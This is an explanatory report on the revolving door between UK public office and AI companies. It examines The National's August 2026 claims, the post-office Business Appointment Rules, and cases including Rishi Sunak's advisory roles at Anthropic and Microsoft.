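# UK politicians taking jobs, advisory roles and money from AI companies

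## What The National reported in August 2026 and where its claims came from

Several former senior British politicians now work for, advise or invest in companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and some serving politicians have financial ties to the industry. These ties matter because ministers and Parliament decide how far to regulate these companies, how easily they can build data centres and which of them win public contracts. In August 2026 The National, a Scottish daily newspaper, reported a number of cases in which current and former politicians had taken donations, hospitality, advisory roles or jobs from companies involved in AI and wider technology. The National's claims below come from Aysu Bicer's (2026) summary of the report, which Anadolu, the Turkish state news agency, published on 26 August.

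The revolving door is the usual name for movement between public office and the industries that government regulates or buys from. One example is Liam Booth-Smith, who was Rishi Sunak's chief of staff when Sunak was prime minister and now runs external affairs at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude chatbot, according to City AM's *Why Westminster's finest keep ending up on Big Tech's payroll*. Sunak had hosted Anthropic in Downing Street in 2023. Research by Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin and her colleagues, which Holyrood magazine covered in May 2026, found that the AI industry had in some cases benefited from such moves.

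A conflict of interest exists when a private interest could affect, or could reasonably seem to affect, how someone performs a public duty, even if that person does nothing wrong. Democracy for Sale reported in *UK minister holds six-figure stake in Trump's AI chatbot builder* that Lord Stockwood, investment minister in Keir Starmer's government, owned shares worth at least £100,000 in the American company Perplexity AI. News publishers were suing Perplexity over copyright at the time, and the government had proposed a change to copyright law that campaigners thought would help AI companies. A government spokesperson replied that the proper checks with the independent adviser and senior officials had taken place.

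Lobbying, which is any attempt to influence what government decides, is legal and often routine. Joel Kaplan, a Meta vice-president, gave Varun Chandra, the prime minister's chief business adviser, feedback on Britain's "regulatory landscape". Eastern Eye's *Starmer adviser Varun Chandra met US tech firms in private talks* describes their conversation as one of a series. The anti-corruption group Transparency International said such meetings should count as lobbying. Downing Street called them an expected part of Chandra's job.

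### Parliament, government and the aim of becoming an AI "superpower"

Voters elect members of Parliament (MPs) to the House of Commons, while peers sit in the House of Lords without election. The prime minister chooses ministers from both houses, which is how Stockwood became a minister without ever having won an election. Ministers run departments with the help of permanent civil servants and special advisers, who are political appointees paid as temporary civil servants.

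Select committees are cross-party groups of MPs that scrutinise a department or a subject. They take evidence and publish reports, but they cannot make rules. In April 2016, one of them questioned Baroness Browning, then chair of the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (Acoba), which advised former ministers on new jobs until it closed in October 2025. The transcript, the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), records Tom Tugendhat as one of the MPs present. A decade later, The National's list included Tugendhat as someone Acoba had advised. The most important committee for AI is the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. In July 2026 it warned in a report that the UK might not be able to rely even on its allies for access to technology, a concern that the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the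 UK cannot rely on access* (2026) applied to the most advanced AI systems.

Three prime ministers held office while these ties formed. Sunak, a Conservative, governed until Labour won the July 2024 election. Starmer followed, and Andy Burnham, also Labour, replaced him in July 2026. The government's website now files the older announcements under "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government". One of them, *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*, put a year's investment at £2.9 billion.

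The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had led on AI policy, was also abolished in July 2026. It had begun badly. *The silent coup*, a New Statesman investigation by Will Dunn (2026), describes civil servants who spent months there without an office or email addresses, and a contest between DSIT, its own Office for AI, the Government Digital Service and several other bodies for control of AI policy. A new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) took over part of DSIT's work, so meetings and job applications from the Starmer years are often recorded under DSIT's name. The government kept a minister for AI. Kanishka Narayan, a Welsh Labour MP, held that post in October 2026, when *AI Minister Kanishka Narayan criticised in new book*, by Martin Shipton, reported on criticism of Narayan's business connections.

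Bicer opens with the government's push to make the UK an "AI superpower", an ambition that also predates Burnham. Dunn traces the commitment to a cabinet meeting in November 2024, where Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI company DeepMind, told ministers that AI would bring growth and a faster, more productive state. Starmer had already talked privately with Hassabis, with the entrepreneur Matt Clifford, who had advised Sunak on AI, and with Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister. Blair's institute had estimated that AI could save the government £37bn a year. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, later spoke of a "£45bn jackpot". Clifford had been more guarded, saying months before the meeting that savings would require ministers to rip up and rebuild parts of the state.

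The AI Opportunities Action Plan followed in January 2025. It aimed to attract investment in data centres, but energy soon became an obstacle. Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025) cites an estimate that powering a 100-megawatt data centre costs four times as much in the UK as in the United States. The one-year update to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* lists five AI Growth Zones, areas with faster planning permission and help with energy for data centres, and a Sovereign AI Unit meant to support home-grown AI.

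The Conservatives did not oppose any of this in principle. In October 2024 Sunak, then leader of the opposition, used Prime Minister's Questions to urge Starmer to make the UK a world leader in AI (Sofia Villegas, *Sunak asks Starmer to 'find his inner tech bro' during PMQs*, 2024). Within a year Acoba was advising Sunak on a job at Microsoft. Burnham has sounded more worried, warning that AI could develop faster than humans can control it (PoliticsHome, *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?*, 2026). Most of the ties The National listed had formed under the previous two prime ministers.

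### What The National claimed

Sunak is the most senior recent office-holder on the list. Bicer reports that Sunak took advisory roles with Anthropic and Microsoft, and that Acoba saw a risk of "unfair access and influence". Acoba barred Sunak from lobbying the government on Anthropic's behalf. Sunak said the work would be internally focused and the earnings would go to charity. Bicer also writes that Acoba tied the risk to Sunak's own "significant interest in UK Government policy", which seems garbled because the phrase fits an employer much better than an adviser.

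George Osborne, a former Conservative chancellor of the exchequer (finance minister), joined OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to lead its international expansion. Nick Clegg, a Liberal Democrat who was deputy prime minister in the coalition government, ran public policy for Meta, the owner of Facebook, and now invests in AI. Tugendhat, a serving Conservative MP, took a paid advisory role with Brox.ai, which Bicer describes as an AI-powered insights firm. Acoba judged that there was a low risk of anyone seeing the job as a reward for his decisions in office. It attached conditions, including a two-year ban on lobbying the government for the company.

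Unlike the other claims, the one about Blair concerns an organisation. The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change gets most of its money from Larry Ellison, the American technology billionaire, and Amazon and Microsoft also fund it. Bicer adds that the institute advised the Treasury on using AI across government, but does not say when or what it advised.

The National also said that Labour ministers had reportedly held more than 200 meetings with Silicon Valley firms in less than two years, and that the Commons science committee was examining the links between politicians and the industry.

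The opening line about donations and hospitality has very little support. Bicer names no politician who accepted either and gives no sums. The closest example is the funding of Blair's institute, which went to an organisation rather than a serving politician. The National's full article may well have listed examples, but there are none in the summary. The claims about jobs and advisory roles are much better supported, since each identifies a person and a company.

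### Where the claims came from

Most of this was already public. Clegg's time at Meta, from 2018 to 2025, was well known when Computer Weekly wrote about it in June 2026. Osborne's appointment had also been covered, including in eWeek's *Ex-UK Chancellor Osborne Joins OpenAI*, which cited a BBC report and described the job as managing director of a programme called OpenAI for Countries. Rose Whiffen of Transparency International UK notes in a piece on the weakness of the rules that Osborne lost ministerial office in summer 2016, so the move to OpenAI came many years after any decision Osborne took at the Treasury.

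Acoba closed at least ten months before The National's report appeared, so anything it wrote about Sunak or Tugendhat was at least that old. One of the primary documents is Acoba's *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Microsoft job, last updated on 9 October 2025. It describes Sunak as an MP as well as a former prime minister. Bicer's summary doesn't mention that Sunak is an MP and describes only Tugendhat as a current member. In mid-2026, PoliticsHome still reported that Sunak held both advisory jobs.

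Other outlets had also described the pattern before The National did. The Spectator Australia's *Why Big Tech keeps hiring Britain's former politicians* (9 February 2026) grouped Sunak and Osborne with Booth-Smith and Cass Horowitz, another former Downing Street adviser. City AM's March article named the same four and Clegg, who had just joined the board of Nscale, a British company that rents out computing power for AI. In April, Dunn had named Ellison's foundation as the main funder of Blair's institute.

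The figure of 200 meetings is harder to trace, because Bicer attributes it only to "reports" and it does not match earlier counts. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* reports 161 meetings in the last six months of 2024 alone, but includes senior civil servants as well as ministers. A Guardian analysis, relayed in Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *شركات التكنولوجيا... نفوذ سياسي في بريطانيا*, counted at least 639 in the two years to October 2025, but it included lobby groups as well as companies and began while Sunak was still in office. Both counts average about 27 meetings a month, while 200 meetings in a little under two years is roughly ten a month. A count limited to Labour ministers and Silicon Valley firms could well be lower without contradicting the other two. Until someone identifies its source, the figure is best treated as a rough indication that contact was frequent.

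The only critic Bicer quotes is Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, who feared that technology companies might be hiring people from the top of previous governments "to water down much-needed regulation". His words had also appeared before, in a December 2025 Guardian article that described him as a member of the human rights committee. Bicer mentions Sobel and the science committee in the same sentence, so a reader could easily think Sobel was speaking for that committee, but the Guardian's description doesn't support that reading.

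The Guardian's December article also described the committee's role more modestly, saying it was "monitoring" the revolving door, while Bicer writes that it is "examining the issue". "Examining" suggests that the committee has begun to take evidence, whereas "monitoring" can mean just following the news. The summary mentions no hearing, call for evidence or terms of reference, so "monitoring" is the safer description of the committee's role as of August 2026.

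By Bicer's account, The National's own contribution was to assemble the list. The summary contains no leaked document, no previously secret payment and no allegation that anyone broke a rule. In the two cases where Bicer cites Acoba, the politicians had gone through the official process and received conditions. That leaves a complaint about what the rules permit and Sobel's suspicion about what the companies are buying. Sobel described this as something the companies "may" be doing, and nothing in the summary tests it.

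The list was soon out of date. In September Clifford joined Anthropic, a move openDemocracy attacked in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* (2026). The same month Tom Watson, a peer and former deputy leader of the Labour party, became a senior vice-president at Palantir, the American data company with a £330m role in the National Health Service. Martha Dark (2026) of the campaign group Foxglove, who opposed the appointment, noted in *Palantir's New Senior VP Swaps Lords Pass for Labour Leverage* that Watson was taking leave of absence from the Lords for the job.

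More systematic counts published in the autumn show the scale better than a few famous names can. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption found that 38 ministers, senior civil servants and special advisers, nine of them from DSIT, had taken posts at companies working in AI between July 2024 and September 2026, according to UA.News' *UK government held 137 meetings with businesses on data centres*. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) reports that lobbying contacts about AI with ministers in London and Edinburgh and with members of the Scottish Parliament rose from 42 in 2022 to almost 500 in 2025.

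One of the safeguards that Bicer describes, Sunak's lobbying ban, would also have expired by the time The National published its report in August 2026. City AM reports that the ban lasted two years, so it would have ended in July 2026 if counted from the day Sunak left Downing Street in July 2024.

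## How the rules on jobs after public office work

Sunak's lobbying ban came from the Business Appointment Rules, the government's rules on jobs that ministers, special advisers and civil servants take after leaving office. The rules date from 1975 and belong to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to Allott's *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026). Under the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for ministers*, it is in the public interest for former ministers to go into business or return to an old career, provided the new job gives no cause for suspicion. The main worries are that ministers might make decisions with a future employer in mind, and that the employer might then benefit from official information.

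### Who has to apply, and who decides

Acoba advised the most senior officials as well as former ministers. Its chair, Lord Pickles, criticised the system well before Acoba closed, in *Advisory Committee on Business Appointments*, a July 2024 press release about the committee's work since 2020. "The system is bust and needs fixing," he said. He complained that breaking the rules had no real consequences, and that the committee had to spend time on unpaid jobs unrelated to anything the applicant had done in office. Civil Service World's *Revolving-doors shakeup* quotes Pat McFadden, the minister who announced the closure, calling the system "too slow" and saying it put people off government roles.

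On 13 October 2025, the day after the closure, Nick Thomas-Symonds, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament how the government had divided Acoba's work. Former ministers now go to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, whom the prime minister appoints and who also advises on the conduct of ministers still in office. The most senior civil servants and special advisers go to the Civil Service Commission, the statutory body that oversees civil service recruitment. Everyone else deals with their old department, as before. The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* set different procedures for officials according to seniority:

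| Former post | Who advises | Who takes the final decision | How long the rules last | Which jobs need an application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Independent Adviser | Nobody else: the former minister must follow the advice | Two years | All, paid or unpaid |
| Permanent secretary (head of a department) or director general | Civil Service Commission | Prime minister, or foreign secretary for diplomats | Two years | All, paid or unpaid |
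| Most senior special advisers | Civil Service Commission | Permanent secretary of the old department | Two years | All, except jobs with their party |
| Other special advisers | Old department | Its permanent secretary | One or two years, by seniority | All, except jobs with their party |
| Director or deputy director | Old department | Old department | Two years | Only if a trigger applies |
| More junior civil servant | Old department | Old department | Usually one year | Only if a trigger applies |

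There are seven triggers for an application, including official dealings with the new employer in the last two years, responsibility for a decision that affected it, access to its competitors' commercially sensitive information, and a new job that involves lobbying the government. Officials must decide for themselves, with help from their department's human resources team, whether any trigger applies. A deputy director who had never dealt with an AI company and knew nothing confidential that affected it could join it without applying to anyone, but a former minister would have to apply even to sit unpaid on its advisory board.

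### From the application to the published letter

Former ministers fill in one of two forms. The short one (Level 1) is for unpaid roles, charity trusteeships, academic posts, journalism and joining a speakers' agency. Every other job needs the longer Level 2 form. Under the guidance that accompanies the rules, the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules*, a job still counts as paid if the applicant waives the money or gives it to charity. Advisory roles like Sunak's, with the earnings going to charity, would therefore need the longer form today. Single speeches and newspaper articles need no application.

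On the Level 2 form, the applicant describes the job in detail and discloses any ministerial involvement in related matters. The Independent Adviser then consults the permanent secretary of the applicant's old department, where officials check the applicant's account and suggest conditions. The Adviser can also ask them, in confidence, about the applicant's contact with the prospective employer or its competitors, and about the department's contracts or regulatory dealings with those companies. The question about competitors matters a good deal in AI because a handful of companies seek the same contracts and the same minister may have met all of them. A former technology secretary who joined OpenAI, for example, might know much more confidential information about Google than about OpenAI.

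The quality of the advice therefore depends heavily on how candid and careful the department is. In 2022 Pickles accused departments of "rubber stamping" appointments they should not have backed, as Civil Service World's *Departing ministers warned not to break anti-lobbying rules amid reshuffle* reported.

Next the Independent Adviser sends the applicant provisional advice. The applicant can dispute it or add information, and has to accept the conditions before the Adviser makes the advice final. Signing a contract or announcing the job before then is a breach of the rules. The Adviser may tell the new employer the conditions. The Adviser aims to complete the process within four weeks.

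Applications from the most senior officials are handled in much the same way, except that a panel of civil service commissioners considers them and someone in government must then approve the panel's advice. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Application Process*, most cases go to the prime minister's team. The Commission allows 7 working days for simpler cases and 14 for the rest.

The advice letter stays confidential until the applicant starts or announces the job. If the applicant decides not to pursue the job, the letter is never published. This protects people who were only exploring an offer, but it also hides the cases in which strict advice put someone off, which would be the best evidence that the system deters anything.

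A letter's publication date can also mislead readers about who gave the advice. When Acoba closed, it had already written letters about some jobs that the applicants had not yet announced. Those letters were published later, and the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards had no part in them, according to the Adviser's *Advice issued under the Business Appointment Rules for Ministers*.

### What the advisers weigh and what they can impose

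The Independent Adviser has to consider three things in a minister's case. The first is whether the job could look like a reward for past favours. The second is whether the applicant knows anything that would give the employer an unfair advantage, such as competitors' trade secrets or unannounced policy. The third is any other concern about propriety that arises directly from the applicant's time as a minister. In the annual report for 2025-26, the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards (2026), Sir Laurie Magnus, also describes the more specific risk that a former minister might exploit contacts made in office.

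The test is whether the applicant's old position could lead someone to suggest that a favour took place, and it doesn't require proof of one. When an adviser finds a "low" risk of reward, as Acoba did with Tugendhat, it is judging how the job might look given the known facts. It hasn't investigated the applicant's decisions, and a finding of high risk would not be an accusation.

Three standard conditions then apply to almost everyone at this level:

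- Former ministers and officials must never use privileged information from their time in office. This condition has no end date.
- They must not lobby the government for the new employer, or use their government contacts to help it, for two years after leaving office.
- They must not work on the employer's bids for government money or contracts during the same two years. They may work on contracts that the employer already holds, as long as they use no privileged information or contacts.

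Former cabinet ministers and permanent secretaries must also wait at least three months before starting a job. The advisers can waive the wait or extend it to up to two years. In harder cases they can bar an applicant from working on particular subjects or with particular clients. If no condition would deal with the risk, they can advise that the job is unsuitable while the rules still apply. The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, in its guidance for applicants, says former officials should stay out of any sector for which they held regulatory or commercial responsibility, although it allows exceptions. The guidance for ministers does not include this expectation.

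Acoba handled 416 applications from former ministers and 401 from senior officials between 2020 and 2024, and it recommended restrictions in all but one case. The Institute for Government notes that the ministerial code also bans former ministers from lobbying for two years. The lobbying bans in the letters to Sunak and Tugendhat are therefore no sign that Acoba found their jobs especially worrying. The conditions that an adviser adds to the standard ones, or relaxes, are more informative.

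The definition of lobbying matters more than the length of the ban. A former minister under the ban may not ask for a meeting on behalf of the company they work for, make introductions, ask the government for a decision or promote the company's position on their own initiative. They may answer a government invitation, sit at a roundtable, supply factual information, respond to a formal consultation and see old colleagues socially. So if a department invited an AI company to discuss regulation, the company could send a former minister who was still banned from lobbying, although the minister would not have been allowed to ask for the invitation. The standard conditions also let former ministers advise the company privately, using the general experience they gained in office.

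The guidance expects applicants not to become in-house lobbyists or join a lobbying firm unless the employer commits to keeping their work separate from the lobbying and can show how. Consultants have to come back for advice on each new client, but someone who joins a large advisory firm with a changing list of clients normally gets a general restriction on the scope of the job instead.

### Michael Potter and the trade body UKAI

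*Advisory Board Member, UKAI Trade Organisation Limited* (2026), a short letter from the Civil Service Commission, shows how the Commission applies these tests to a job in AI. Michael Potter led the digital, data and technology profession across the civil service as Government Chief Digital Officer until he left on 5 November 2024. He applied to take a paid, part-time seat on the advisory board of UKAI, a trade association for AI companies that gives the government advice and analysis on AI policy. The letter contains the Commission's advice of 17 February 2026 and the reasoning behind it.

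The Cabinet Office told the Commission that Potter had not met UKAI or made decisions about it while in office, and that the department had no contract with it. The Commission agreed that the risk of the job looking like a reward was limited. It was slightly more concerned about information, because Potter had probably seen a wide range of material that could help an AI trade body, though more than 14 months had passed and much of it would have dated. It was most concerned about influence, because a former official of Potter's seniority would have a network in government that could give UKAI an unfair advantage.

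It therefore added two conditions to the standard three. Potter could not initiate engagement with the government on UKAI's behalf, and he could not advise UKAI on policy or operational matters in which he had played a material role as an official. The second condition also covered any UKAI partner or client with which he had had a material relationship. Potter and UKAI both confirmed that he would comply with the lobbying ban, and UKAI also accepted the other conditions.

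The letter is careful by the standards of the system, and there is no suggestion that Potter broke its terms. But the assessment came from the Cabinet Office, and the letter records no view from DSIT, where Potter had also worked. Potter described helping to shape UKAI's policy positions as part of the job, and the conditions allowed him to do this on any subject he had not handled in government. Colleagues could then take those positions to ministers.

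The four two-year conditions also restricted Potter in the seat for only about eight months, because the two years ran from when he left the civil service and he took up the seat in March 2026. They ended on 5 November 2026. Only the condition on privileged information still applies.

### Looser terms for less senior officials

Departments decide most cases below the top grades, and they can set weaker conditions. DSIT (2026) published four such decisions for the first three months of the year. One allowed its head of AI incubation to join the Tony Blair Institute as an AI engineer on 13 April, 13 days after leaving the civil service. DSIT imposed a one-year lobbying ban but still allowed contact with the government about the institute's work "on matters aligned with government policy", and with DSIT itself to build and maintain day-to-day relationships.

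Those exceptions are wide, because the institute and the government both promote the use of AI in government. They are also hard to reconcile with the Commission's approach to Potter, who was not allowed to make the first contact. But DSIT used the same exceptions in all four decisions, including one for a communications director who joined the England and Wales Cricket Board, so the wording was not a favour to the institute. It looks like a template that nobody adapted to the risks of each job.

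This inconsistency is one reason the government asked the Civil Service Commission to start auditing departments. The first audits covered 20 departments, according to *Civil Service Commission launches review of revolving-doors rules* (Markson, 2026), and the Commission published its initial findings on 17 September 2026. In November it followed with a review of the rules for senior officials and special advisers, whose recommendations are covered with the other reform proposals.

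### How many people apply

Magnus decided on 61 applications from former ministers between 13 October 2025 and 31 March 2026. The figure, from the annual report for 2025-26, covers less than half the year because Acoba handled ministers' applications before then. Seven of the 61 had arrived while Acoba was winding down and no longer taking new cases. Of the rest, 18 used the short form and 36 the long one. Magnus took an average of 3.5 working days to give provisional advice on the short applications and 14.9 on the long ones, and missed the 20-day target only once, in a complex case.

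That answers McFadden's complaint about speed fairly well. It is much weaker evidence of whether the advice was any good, because the report does not break the 61 down by industry, employer or the conditions Magnus attached, and does not give the number of breaches. The total also doesn't show how many ministers want outside work, since one person may apply several times. It was probably higher because everyone who left government with Sunak in July 2024 was still within the two-year limit during those months.

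Less data is available on officials. The Civil Service Commission considered 20 cases in its first seven weeks (*Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends*, 2025), and since August 2026 it has published monthly data on how long its casework takes. Many departments now publish the number of applications they receive from less senior staff, but DSIT did not when Transparency International UK (2026) checked for its evidence to the Ethics and Integrity Commission. None of these totals separates AI companies from other employers, so they can't be used to check Spotlight on Corruption's count of 38 moves into the AI industry.

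### What happens to people who break the rules

Under the ministerial code, former ministers "must abide by" the Independent Adviser's advice. But the code is not law, and neither Magnus nor Acoba before him has had the power to stop a former minister from taking a job. When someone breaks the rules, Magnus writes to them, generally publishes the letter and may inform the prime minister, and Acoba could do little more.

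The government added a financial penalty in October 2025. Ministers usually receive a severance payment when they leave office, and the prime minister can now ask a former minister who has seriously breached the rules to repay it. Thomas-Symonds's statement suggests that the payment is worth about three months' ministerial pay, because ministers who return to office within three months must give up their salary for the overlapping period. That is small compared with a senior salary at a technology company. The penalty also depends on the prime minister being willing to pursue a former colleague, quite possibly one from the same party. It does not apply to civil servants, special advisers or ministers who received no severance.

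There is no sign that any prime minister has used the penalty. Magnus's annual report records no repayment up to the end of March 2026, and no case seems to have become public since. Former ministers may have kept to the rules, or nobody may have judged a breach serious enough. The penalty is also new, so the lack of a case is weak evidence either way.

The Ethics and Integrity Commission concluded in July 2026 that the main consequence of a breach in practice is still bad publicity, and noted that critics call the rules "toothless", as Allott reports. It also heard of legal advice that the rules would be unenforceable unless the government was prepared to create criminal sanctions. The last Conservative government had promised to bind ministers with a legal deed instead, but nine months later Spotlight on Corruption's *Britain's revolving door rules are broken* (2024) found that the deed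 had still not been introduced.

### When the rules run out, and whom they never covered

A former minister who waits two years is free to lobby for anyone. The best-known example is David Cameron, the Conservative prime minister until 2016. He joined the finance company Greensill after the two years were up, then lobbied the health secretary and the chancellor on its behalf. The Institute for Government concluded that this was within the letter of the rules, but argued that the case showed they were not working well. The rules stopped applying to Osborne in 2018, well before he took the OpenAI job. Ministers who left government when Burnham took over in July 2026 will be free of them in July 2028.

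A time limit makes more sense for information, which goes out of date, than for contacts. Officials whom a minister promoted, and junior colleagues who have since joined the cabinet, may be more useful to an employer two years after the minister left than on the day itself. But a much longer ban would also restrict people whose old colleagues have all gone, and the Ethics and Integrity Commission warned that tougher enforcement could put talented people off public service.

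The rules apply only to people who were ministers or worked for the Crown, including civil servants on fixed-term contracts or on secondment to other organisations. A backbench MP, select committee chair or opposition spokesperson who has never been a minister can leave Parliament and join an AI company the next day without asking the Independent Adviser, even after years of questioning ministers about AI. Tom Watson's time as deputy leader of the Labour party did not count, because that is a party post and Labour was in opposition. Tugendhat had to seek Acoba's advice about Brox.ai because he had recently been a minister.

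## The jobs taken by former ministers, their aides and a serving MP

Rishi Sunak, his chief of staff Liam Booth-Smith and his security minister Tom Tugendhat all left government in July 2024, so they had to seek advice about any new job until July 2026. George Osborne and Nick Clegg had been out of office for years when they joined technology companies, so they did not have to seek advice.

| Person | Public office and date of leaving | New role | Start | Pay | End of the time-limited conditions |
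|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak | Prime minister, July 2024 | Part-time senior adviser, Anthropic | October 2025 | Shares worth £373,000 for the year, for charity | July 2026 |
| Rishi Sunak | As above | Part-time senior adviser, Microsoft | October 2025 | £741,735 for the year, for charity | July 2026 |
| Liam Booth-Smith | Downing Street chief of staff, July 2024 | Full-time external affairs job, Anthropic | Mid-2025 | No public figure | July 2026 |
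| Tom Tugendhat | Security minister, July 2024 | Advisory board member, Brox.ai | December 2025 | A small shareholding | July 2026 |
| George Osborne | Chancellor, July 2016 | Head of OpenAI for Countries | January 2026 | No public figure | No conditions |
| Nick Clegg | Deputy prime minister, May 2015 | Head of global affairs, Meta | 2018 | Shares reportedly worth over $19m | No conditions |
| Nick Clegg | As above | Board member, Nscale | March 2026 | No public figure | No conditions |

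### Rishi Sunak at Anthropic and Microsoft

AI was one of Sunak's priorities as prime minister. His government published a "pro-innovation" white paper on AI regulation in March 2023. In November he hosted the AI Safety Summit and launched the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which tests new models. The same month he announced that Microsoft would invest £2.5bn in the UK. But his government also passed the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which gave the competition regulator new powers over large technology firms. An inquiry into cloud computing later recommended that the regulator consider using those powers on Microsoft and Amazon.

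Sunak's jobs at Anthropic and Microsoft are similar. He told Acoba that he would give Anthropic's leaders "high level strategic perspectives" on economic and geopolitical trends, rather like an internal think tank. He described the Microsoft job in almost the same words, but it also involves speaking at company events. His entry in the register of MPs' interests lists 9 October 2025 as the start date for both.

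Anthropic pays Rishi Sunak in shares. UK Parliament (2026) lists 3,547 of them for the year from 26 September 2025, worth £373,000 at the start of the contract, for about 70 hours' work, or roughly £5,300 an hour. Microsoft pays him £741,735 in cash for about 96 hours' work, or roughly £7,700 an hour, according to an entry that UK Parliament (2026) added in August. LBC's *Rishi Sunak earning £4.5million a year for just 70 hours of work* treated the £373,000 as a monthly payment, but the register entry covers the whole year.

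Sunak told Acoba that the money would go to the Richmond Project, a numeracy charity he set up with his wife. The register marks both payments as going to a charity but doesn't name it. The form uses the same box for donations already made and those still to come, so the entries don't show how much the charity has received. The shares are probably worth much more than £373,000 now, because Anthropic's value rose steeply before it joined the stock market in November 2026.

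Ian Hogarth, whom Sunak asked to help set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, sold his Anthropic shares before taking the job. He thought a public official who might have to evaluate the company shouldn't own part of it. HuffPost Greece's *Πούλησε τις μετοχές της Anthropic και έχασε τουλάχιστον 10 εκατ. δολάρια*, citing The Times, reports that the sale cost him at least $10m. Sunak received his shares after leaving government, when he no longer had any such power over Anthropic.

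Acoba decided that nobody could reasonably see either job as a reward. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision Sunak had made specifically about Anthropic, and thought it unlikely that he had any direct part in departments' contracts with Microsoft. But checking for decisions about a specific company works better for a minister who picks one bidder for a contract than for a prime minister who sets policy for an industry. Only a handful of companies were building the most advanced models in 2023, so a decision about the sector was close to a decision about those companies. Acoba partly conceded this when it wrote that Sunak's policies might look beneficial to a company such as Anthropic, "directly or indirectly". But if policy for a whole sector counted as a favour, a former prime minister could hardly work anywhere. There is also no evidence that Sunak had either job in mind while in office.

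Acoba's Anthropic and Microsoft letters give different dates for Sunak's contact with Anthropic. The Anthropic letter records only one meeting between them, a roundtable on 24 May 2023 that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, attended. The Microsoft letter lists a discussion of the same subject with OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind on 24 April. April is probably a mistake for May, but Acoba published both letters without reconciling them. The Microsoft letter also lists separate meetings with OpenAI in February 2023 and April 2024, and three with Google or its parent company. OpenAI and Google are Anthropic's main competitors, yet the Anthropic letter contains no such list and refers only to "extensive industry engagement". The Cabinet Office told Acoba that it knew of nothing specific from Sunak's time in office that would give either new employer an unfair advantage.

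Acoba was more worried about influence, and wrote that Anthropic had "a significant interest in UK government policy". This confirms that Bicer's summary applied the phrase to the wrong party. In both letters, Acoba therefore went beyond the standard conditions, limiting Sunak to advice on strategy, macro-economics and geopolitics and barring him from initiating contact with the government for either company. The Cabinet Office had also proposed that he should not advise clients or investors with whom he had had material dealings as prime minister. Acoba left this out of both letters without explanation, perhaps because it did not expect a strategic adviser to have clients.

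In both letters, the two years run from Sunak's "last day in ministerial office", so the lobbying ban ended in early July 2026. The limits on what he could advise about and on starting contact with the government ended at the same time. He had been out of office for 15 months when he started the jobs, so the ban covered only about their first nine months. In October 2026, Antena 3's *Cât câștigă Rishi Sunak din colaborările cu Anthropic, Microsoft și Goldman Sachs* (2026) still described him as an adviser to both companies.

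Sunak still can't lobby for them while he is an MP, because the House of Commons separately bans paid lobbying. MPs must also register their earnings and hours worked, which is the only reason his pay is public, as Acoba's letters don't give figures for it.

Sunak told Acoba that Anthropic approached him after he stepped down as leader of the opposition. He considered himself "a natural fit" because of his 14 years in finance and his understanding of technology, economics and geopolitics, rather than his time in office. But he must have learned a good deal about geopolitics as prime minister. On LinkedIn he wrote that he wanted to help both companies with "the big strategic questions" about making technology work for the economy, security and society.

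### Liam Booth-Smith at Anthropic

Booth-Smith, now a member of the House of Lords, was a special adviser and so had no power to award contracts. He told Acoba that he had come across Anthropic only once in government, at the roundtable in May 2023, where he observed but did not speak. The Cabinet Office confirmed this and said he had taken no part in decisions about the company. It also noted that he got the job through an advertised, open competition. That is decent evidence that the job was not a reward arranged in advance, though it doesn't show how much his Downing Street experience helped him get it.

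He described the job as helping Anthropic develop its policy positions, introducing it to people and organisations across Europe, and working on new projects with its leaders. Acoba published its letter on 24 June 2025, so he had started or announced the job by then. The letter doesn't mention a salary.

The Cabinet Office thought the standard conditions would be enough, but Acoba disagreed and added three more. For two years after leaving government, Booth-Smith could not:

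- advise on any policy he had been specifically involved in at Downing Street, or work with clients he had dealt with there;
- lobby contacts he had made in other governments and organisations to win business for Anthropic;
- have "any engagement" with the UK government on Anthropic's behalf.

The last condition probably had much the same effect as the one on Sunak, who was only told not to start contact. It looks stricter, but Acoba explained in the same letter that Booth-Smith could respond if the government contacted him. Anthropic promised that other senior staff would do any lobbying, and Booth-Smith said it had hired someone to handle relations with the UK government. Like Michael Potter at UKAI, he could still help write positions for colleagues to take to ministers.

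By March 2026 City AM was calling Booth-Smith Anthropic's "external affairs chief", which sounds more senior than the role described in the letter. City AM may have used the title loosely, but if the job had expanded by then, he would have had to report the change and might have needed fresh advice. The time-limited conditions ended in July 2026, but the House of Lords also bans paid lobbying, and he told Acoba that he would keep to that rule afterwards.

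### Tom Tugendhat at Brox.ai

Tugendhat's job raises the least concern of the three. Brox.ai builds "digital twins" of consumers, AI models that predict how people will behave, so that businesses can test ideas without running a survey. Tugendhat had no contact with the company as security minister and made no decisions about it. Acoba considered whether he might know something useful about AI policy, because the areas he had overseen use AI heavily. The Home Office said he had no privileged information that would give Brox an unfair advantage, and Acoba concluded that the job raised no particular concerns about propriety.

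Acoba, not the Independent Adviser, gave this advice, in one of the letters Acoba finished before it closed. Its interim chair, Isabel Doverty, signed the letter, and the government published it once Tugendhat had taken up the role.

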